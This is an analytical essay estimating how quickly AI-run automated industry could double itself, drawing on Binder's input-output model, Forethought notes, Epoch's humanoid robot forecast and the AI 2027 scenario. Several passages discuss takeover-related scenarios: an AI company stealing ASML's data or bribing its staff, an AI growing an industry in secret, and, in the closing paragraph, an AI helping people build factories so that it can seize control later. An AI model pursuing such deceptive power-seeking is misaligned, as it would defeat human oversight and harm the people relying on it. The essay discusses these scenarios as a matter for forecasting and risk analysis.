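These causes are hard to tell apart, as a new foil plant shows. In November 2026 the Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku announced that it would build a factory in Malaysia for copper foil, including foil for high-frequency circuit boards, and start production in April 2031. Evertiq's *Mitsui Kinzoku to build ¥190 billion copper foil plant in Malaysia* (2026) gives the budget as 144 billion yen for equipment, 32 billion for buildings and 14 billion for land. Mitsui Kinzoku already has a subsidiary nearby, so it knows the country and can probably draw on experienced staff, but it still plans to take more than four years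 from the announcement to the start of production.

Another foil plant, announced the same month in Kazakhstan, is due to start its first phase in the second quarter of 2029, after about two and a half years (Evertiq's *Londian Wason, Naikan to build electrodeposited copper foil facility* (2026)). This suggests that four and a half years is not a physical minimum for a foil plant, although both dates are only plans and Mitsui Kinzoku makes unusually thin foil that may need slower or scarcer machines.

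Equipment accounts for 76% of Mitsui Kinzoku's budget, so machine delivery times may explain part of the wait. The company may also have chosen the date to match expected demand. It plans to add capacity in steps until fiscal 2033 and is expanding elsewhere in the meantime. When the Malaysian plant is complete, two-thirds of the company's capacity for its thinnest foil will still be at other sites.

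### Which delays are hard

Construction is probably the easiest of these delays to shorten. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, but builders can load it earlier or use sections cast elsewhere. In early 2020, workers in Wuhan built a hospital for 1,000 patients from prefabricated units in about ten days. A factory can't be built that quickly because it needs stronger floors and far more pipes and cables, but Tesla's Shanghai plants suggest that a year is enough for many kinds of factory.

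The table sorts the delays for a large new factory, with a customer who starts in December 2026.

| Delay | Within one year | Within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and structure | Soft with an existing building, otherwise partly soft | Soft |
| Permits | Soft only if the government cooperates | Mostly soft |
| Electricity | Partly soft: many small generators | Mostly soft |
| Large transformers and turbines | Hard for a new buyer | Partly soft |
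| Ordinary machine tools | Mostly soft | Soft |
| Scarcest board and chip machines | Hard | Soft if suppliers expand soon |
| Specialized parts with one supplier | Hard | Partly soft: redesign or a second supplier |
| Qualification and ramp | Partly soft | Soft |
| Suppliers' doubts about demand | Soft, but the new capacity comes later | Soft |

Within one year, the main obstacle is getting the scarce machines, and the best way around it is to find ones that already exist. A few board factories are closing even during the shortage. Unimicron is shutting its plant in Geldern, Germany, and another board maker, Kubatronik, has filed for insolvency, according to Evertiq's report on the Global Electronics Association's alert. A buyer could take over such a plant with its machines, permits and power connection, and perhaps rehire its staff. Older machines may not be able to make 40-layer boards,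 and the new owner would still have to find laminate, but for ordinary boards a takeover could save years.

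## How fast automated industry could multiply itself

A customer who orders a machine depends on factories that already exist. An AI that could run factories with robots could instead use their output to build more factories and robots. Growth would then compound, and the useful measure would be the doubling time, which is how long a system of factories takes to produce a second copy of itself. The world economy has recently grown about 3% a year, a pace at which it doubles in a little over two decades.

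### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear phones with cameras so that an AI can watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They reach this figure by multiplying a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run companies and a twofold gain from office workers who move to manual jobs.

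The gain happens only once, because people can work only so efficiently. The estimated gain may also be too high, since workers can't use material they don't have. Coaching every worker at a glass-fabric mill would not produce ten times as much fabric if the looms already run day and night.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. The first calculation compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note has "bn", apparently by mistake). If all that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year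 or less.

The second calculation estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night as well as the best workers might replace six average ones and do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the factories also have to double every year, each must pay for itself in one year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

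Both calculations rely on prices, which can fail to reflect a shortage. A robot that has earned $100,000 by driving a van has earned enough to buy another, but somebody still has to make it. If every owner tried to buy a second robot at once, there would not be enough gears to build them all right away.

Growth could also speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on past cost reductions in other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take three years. The next three would then take a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. After five and a quarter years, there would be 512 times as many robots, if there were enough materials and energy.

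The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build other machines. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a guide to how fast such machines could possibly multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains, so they can do more complicated things than bacteria. These animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but not how to build an artificial one. The main difficulty is still the uncertain path from proteins to dry machines.

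Shrinking ordinary machines might help sooner. An engineer commenting on part three of Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimated that a machine shop one-fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. Ovens and electric motors were among the exceptions.

### Binder's input-output model

The most detailed calculation of the second stage comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, lists the value of the electricity, ore and machining behind each dollar of metal. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Binder recounts that the economist Wassily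 Leontief used input-output tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

As an example of the calculation, suppose an economy makes only one product. For every $100 of yearly output, it uses up $50 of that product as material and $10 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves $40 for expansion. If each additional $100 of yearly output needs $70 of equipment, the economy can grow at a rate of 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57 per year.

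With many industries, the same reasoning gives an equation:

**x = Ax + Dx + gBx**

Here x is the list of every industry's output, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials an industry uses, D the equipment it must replace, and B the buildings and equipment it needs. In this equation, industries use all their output for materials, replacements or expansion, leaving nothing for consumers. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same steady rate, and no economy with the same production methods can sustain a faster rate. Economists call this rate the maximum balanced growth rate, or the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician who studied it.

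In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder puts the rate at 0.61 per year for the United States, using tables from 2017 with 398 industries and treating labour as free. A simplified table with 71 industries gives 0.57. Because the growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the rate, and 0.693 ÷ 0.57 is about 1.2 years. (Output would grow by 77% in a year rather than 57%, because new equipment starts helping to make more equipment at once.)

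Counting the cost of robots and computers, instead of assuming free labour, lowers the rate only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time would rise to 2.1 years.

Fuel is a greater concern. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the world's oil reserves. If equipment ran around the clock, switching entirely to solar power and batteries would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 per year, which is a doubling time of about a year and a half.

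### Why the first doubling takes years

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would be 17% of output, compared with 1% of American output now, and primary metals would be nearly 7%, compared with 0.6%. Homes, shops and hospitals contribute almost nothing to making more factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) therefore calculates how quickly the present economy could change while producing as much for consumers as it does today.

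Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and the rest of the economy can supply plenty of what they need. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow most slowly, because they are already a large industry and need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Since every factory needs power, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| | Free labour | Robots and computers paid for | Same, with equipment running all day |
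|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate, per year | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Doubling time at that rate | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| Utilities reach twice today's output | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Running equipment day and night, as in a wartime emergency, saves far more time than making labour free. A factory that moves from one shift to three can raise its output without new buildings or machines.

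These times assume that new equipment starts working immediately and that consumption never rises. If the economy invests half its output and new equipment takes half a year to start producing, the emergency figure rises from 2.4 years to 4.3, and the next doubling takes another 2.3 years. Binder finds that the most plausible combinations give a first doubling in four to five years. Investing 30% of output with a one-year delay gives 6.7 years.

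Salvaging parts from existing buildings and equipment would hardly speed up growth. The United States has about $50 trillion of these assets, but people still use most of them, and much of the rest is housing. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of their value, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner.

### Comparing the model with measured delays

Binder's 4.3 years start when AI can already do every job at a reasonable cost. They exclude the years before that, when companies such as Tesla are still trying to make a robot hand that lasts. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected 10 to 20 years between a fully capable prototype and 100 million or more affordable robots. AI engineers could shorten that period, but some of it would come before the 4.3 years begin.

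Partial automation may produce much less growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti modelled an economy in which output depends heavily on "weak links", the tasks still done by people, whose productivity improves slowly. In their model, automation made output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without it, and 19% higher by 2060. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer if the remaining task is easy to learn, but not if it is polishing lenses for chip-making machines, or if the machines themselves are in short supply.

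A more serious problem is that industry averages can hide bottlenecks. Suppose ninety-nine of an industry's hundred companies can double their output in four months, but the last, which makes a part all the others need, takes three years. The average looks fast, but the industry can't finish its products without that part. Using 398 industries instead of 71 raises the growth rate slightly but doesn't reveal such a part, because each row of the finer table still combines many different products. It would not show, for example, the Japanese component for which a maker of laser machines faced a 40-month wait.

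The model also assumes that all growth above today's level comes from American factories. The United States doesn't make complete EUV lithography machines, and it imports much of its glass fabric and many precision motors. An economy growing at Binder's rate would have to either learn to make these things or persuade other countries to expand equally fast.

The model accounts for waiting lists only indirectly. In the third part, Binder counts the three months it takes to make a large transformer but not the time spent in the queue, which is most of the actual wait. This is reasonable for an economy that has already rebalanced, because queues form when orders exceed capacity, and adding capacity would remove them. It is less reasonable for the first few years. The model limits each industry to its installed capacity, but it assumes that a machinery industry can make whichever machines the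 economy needs most. In practice, a factory that makes excavators can't simply start making transformers.

In a simplified equation from the same work, if new equipment starts producing only after a delay of L years, the growth rate falls from r to the value of g that solves g = r × e^(−gL). With r at 0.79 and L at 2.5 years, equal to the longest waits for circuit-board machinery, g is about 0.34. The economy would then double every two years instead of every 10 or 11 months, but growth would still be about ten times faster than today's. The measured delays are therefore a stronger reason to doubt a quick start than to doubt fast growth later.

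Binder's planner also moves resources instantly to wherever they help growth most. Real companies are slowed by existing contracts and doubts about future demand, and converting a factory requires training and tools. Even in wartime, General Motors' eastern plants needed about two years to switch from making cars to making aircraft in high volume. Binder acknowledges that investors might be slow to redirect capital at first. But by the time AI can do every job, companies may already have built many of the necessary factories.

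### Faster production methods

Assuming fixed production methods also makes the estimated doubling time too long. American factories in 2017 used expensive machines because workers were expensive. With cheap robots, it could make sense to use simpler equipment and more labor, so Binder lets the model use methods from as far back as 1947. Binder also removes the offices and payroll departments that exist only for human workers, and replaces some long-lived equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Together, these changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

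Removing the offices is the most convincing of these changes. The estimates of how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment came from the AI model Claude, and Binder notes that no measurements support them. Better management adds little. A factory at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory, but only about a third of that gap comes from things AI could copy, such as management and software. That implies a gain of around 12% for a typical factory, far below the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run companies. The two figures measure productivity differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

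Some of the faster methods also conflict with each other. Binder assumes that AI could cut most production cycles to a third, which would reduce the 90 days a wafer spends in the factory to 30, about as long as an 80-layer chip would take in an empty factory. But the same calculation assumes that equipment runs as much as possible, and wafers have to queue for busy machines. To achieve both, the chip industry would need many more machines for the same output.

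### Would AI speed up chip-making?

Advanced chips are the most likely bottleneck to be overlooked within a larger industry. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, one commenter suspected that chip production would be the hardest part of the economy to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that an industry can make up for long lead times by starting more production. The commenter replied that this depends on whether massive spending can quickly expand such a complex industry. Binder had not studied chips separately and conceded that the model might miss a bottleneck there.

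Sceptics go further and argue that AI would hardly speed up chip-making in its first few years. If AI did all the industry's office work ten times as fast as people do, it could find the causes of faults sooner, plan new factories and train technicians. But a factory would still have to run wafers through thousands of steps to discover which steps were spoiling the chips, and it would still need machines from a handful of suppliers. Robots would add little, because advanced factories already move wafers automatically and need people mainly for repairs. One guess is that capacity for advanced chips would grow by 17 or 18% a year over the first two or three years, instead of about 14%.

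The measured delays support this argument over two or three years. Toolmakers have nearly sold out their 2028 production, and Rapidus still lacks reliable memory cells more than a year after its first very fast wafer run. The guess is less convincing over a decade, because AI could also help suppliers of lenses, lasers and motors expand.

How much this matters for robots depends on how many advanced chips they need. Binder estimates that a server with eight AI processors could replace about 130 workers. At that rate, replacing 100 million workers would take about 6 million processors, or 30 times as many as xAI's Colossus had after its first expansion. Chip companies already make AI processors by the million. But the estimate assumes a computing requirement for human-level work that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing,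 replacing the same number of workers would take 600 million processors, and chip-making would probably become the main limit on growth. A robot's joints need only ordinary microcontrollers, which factories can make on older machines.

### Could an AI company replace ASML?

People also disagree about whether a company with superhuman AI would need the chip industry's cooperation. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, considers whether the country that leads in AI could become economically dominant without attacking anyone. In the LessWrong comments on that article, Davidson argued that ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, would have strong bargaining power. It could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with a rival whose AI had caught up.

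A co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario disagreed, arguing that a company with superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the firm or bribe some of its staff to leave. The company could also offer ASML's suppliers enormous sums to supply it instead, and build its own machines in less than six months.

Davidson doubted that theft would work, because such companies keep secrets on computers with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. Going to the suppliers would also take many months, since ASML's factories contain many years of those suppliers' output.

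Current lead times favour Davidson. Even ASML normally needs 12 to 18 months to deliver an EUV machine, and extra money has not persuaded suppliers with no spare capacity to deliver sooner. An AI might design a machine that doesn't need the scarce parts, but it would then have to get an untested machine working. Buying ASML would be quicker if the Dutch government allowed it. The new owner would get the staff and the designs, but it would still depend on the same suppliers and probably wouldn't get many more machines in the first year.

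### How many robots by 2030?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has based a forecast of robot production on actual factories and parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and estimates how many humanoids the world could be making three years later. It assumes ordinary human managers and mostly leaves out robots that help to build robots.

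Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. At that pace, companies would make 64,000 in 2026. Based on Counterpoint's figures, the total would be about 54,000 if fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, which were about 16,000. That is still very fast growth, though perhaps a little slower than the trend. Denain and Rivière don't expect the trend to be reliable, because most buyers want robots for research or publicity.

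Gear reducers are the tightest constraint identified on humanoid robot production. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, which limits production to 500,000 robots a year even if no other industry gets any. Another type of reducer sets the same limit, because 2 million are made a year and each robot needs four. Hands with many joints could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Cameras, batteries and bearings do not limit production at this scale.

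Making reducers doesn't require a cleanroom or the precision of chipmaking, so their makers can expand. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China when funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

| Humanoids per year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's view |
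|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

The forecast is consistent with Binder's emergency case, in which the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year. It is more useful for the first few years because it shows which parts would run out. Its largest uncertainty is its assumption that ability improves suddenly at the end of 2027.

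### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics argue that a shortage of computing could slow AI research, and that the time needed to build factories could slow AI's effect on the economy. *AI 2027* mainly rejects the first objection, because smarter researchers could use existing computers more efficiently. Superintelligence could therefore arrive before most of the new factories are built.

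In the scenario described in Knowt's study notes *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by mid-2028, including specialized factory equipment. The robot economy takes about a year to double at first, then doubles faster.

A million a month is 12 million a year, which is within or slightly above the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible only at the end of 2030. If only humanoids count, output would have to double about every three months from the third quarter of 2026 until mid-2028 to reach that rate. Counting factory equipment makes the target easier to reach, but the world made only about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Superintelligent managers could certainly outperform ordinary ones, but they would still need reducers from factories that don't yet exist, and building a factory would take six to nine of the remaining months.

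In November 2025, the team added a note to the scenario to clarify that nobody knows exactly when AI will reach human level, and that 2027 was the single most likely year at the time of publication. In the argument about ASML, the co-author called the scenario's industrial explosion an "extremely unconfident best guess" and thought it could also go much faster. Members of the team later wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway for delaying superintelligence. It proposes what governments should do, so its later date doesn't mean the team now expects robot production to take until 2040.

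### One agent or a whole economy

Binder's main results describe an entire country whose industries all supply each other. They say much less about an AI trying to build an industry of its own. A simpler model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* comes closer to that case. Investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into an autonomous sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The sector matches the size of today's economy after:

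**t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gk ÷ s)**

Here g is the growth rate, s is the share of GDP invested, and k is the value of buildings and equipment per dollar of yearly output. Investing 13% of GDP, about what the United States spends on physical capital, gives roughly five years. Investing 0.1%, or about $30 billion a year, gives about twelve. Each tenfold cut in the budget adds only three or four years, so an AI with $30 million a year would seem to need a little over twenty.

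The formula is too optimistic for small investors, because it assumes that they can build a thousandth of every kind of factory. An advanced chip factory costs $10 billion or more, and a smaller one may not be able to make the same chips. An AI with a small budget would have to keep buying chips, motors and machine tools from other companies for most of those twenty years.

Secrecy would make such growth harder. A growing industry needs land, ore and large amounts of electricity, and environmental groups soon noticed xAI's gas turbines in Memphis. A few robots in a rented building could escape notice, but an industry that doubles every year would soon be too large to hide.

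An AI working openly through a company could do much better by selling software and drug designs and spending the income on materials and factories. Davidson points out that suppliers would demand a share of the gains and that governments could tax production on their territory. The *AI 2027* co-author expects the company eventually to stop needing its suppliers or their money.

Their disagreement depends largely on the doubling time. If two rivals start with equal industries that double every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's industry only 41% larger. If the industries double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as large. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether doubling times would fall below three months soon after AI research takes off. No complete industrial system today doubles nearly that fast.

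An AI that wanted control of an industrial base could openly help people build one and try to take control later, since people already have strong commercial and military reasons to build automated factories. It would then have the whole economy's cooperation during the slow early years. Binder expects competition to make such a build-out hard to stop, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that did not. But a reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder by Fin Moorhouse, objected that the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.
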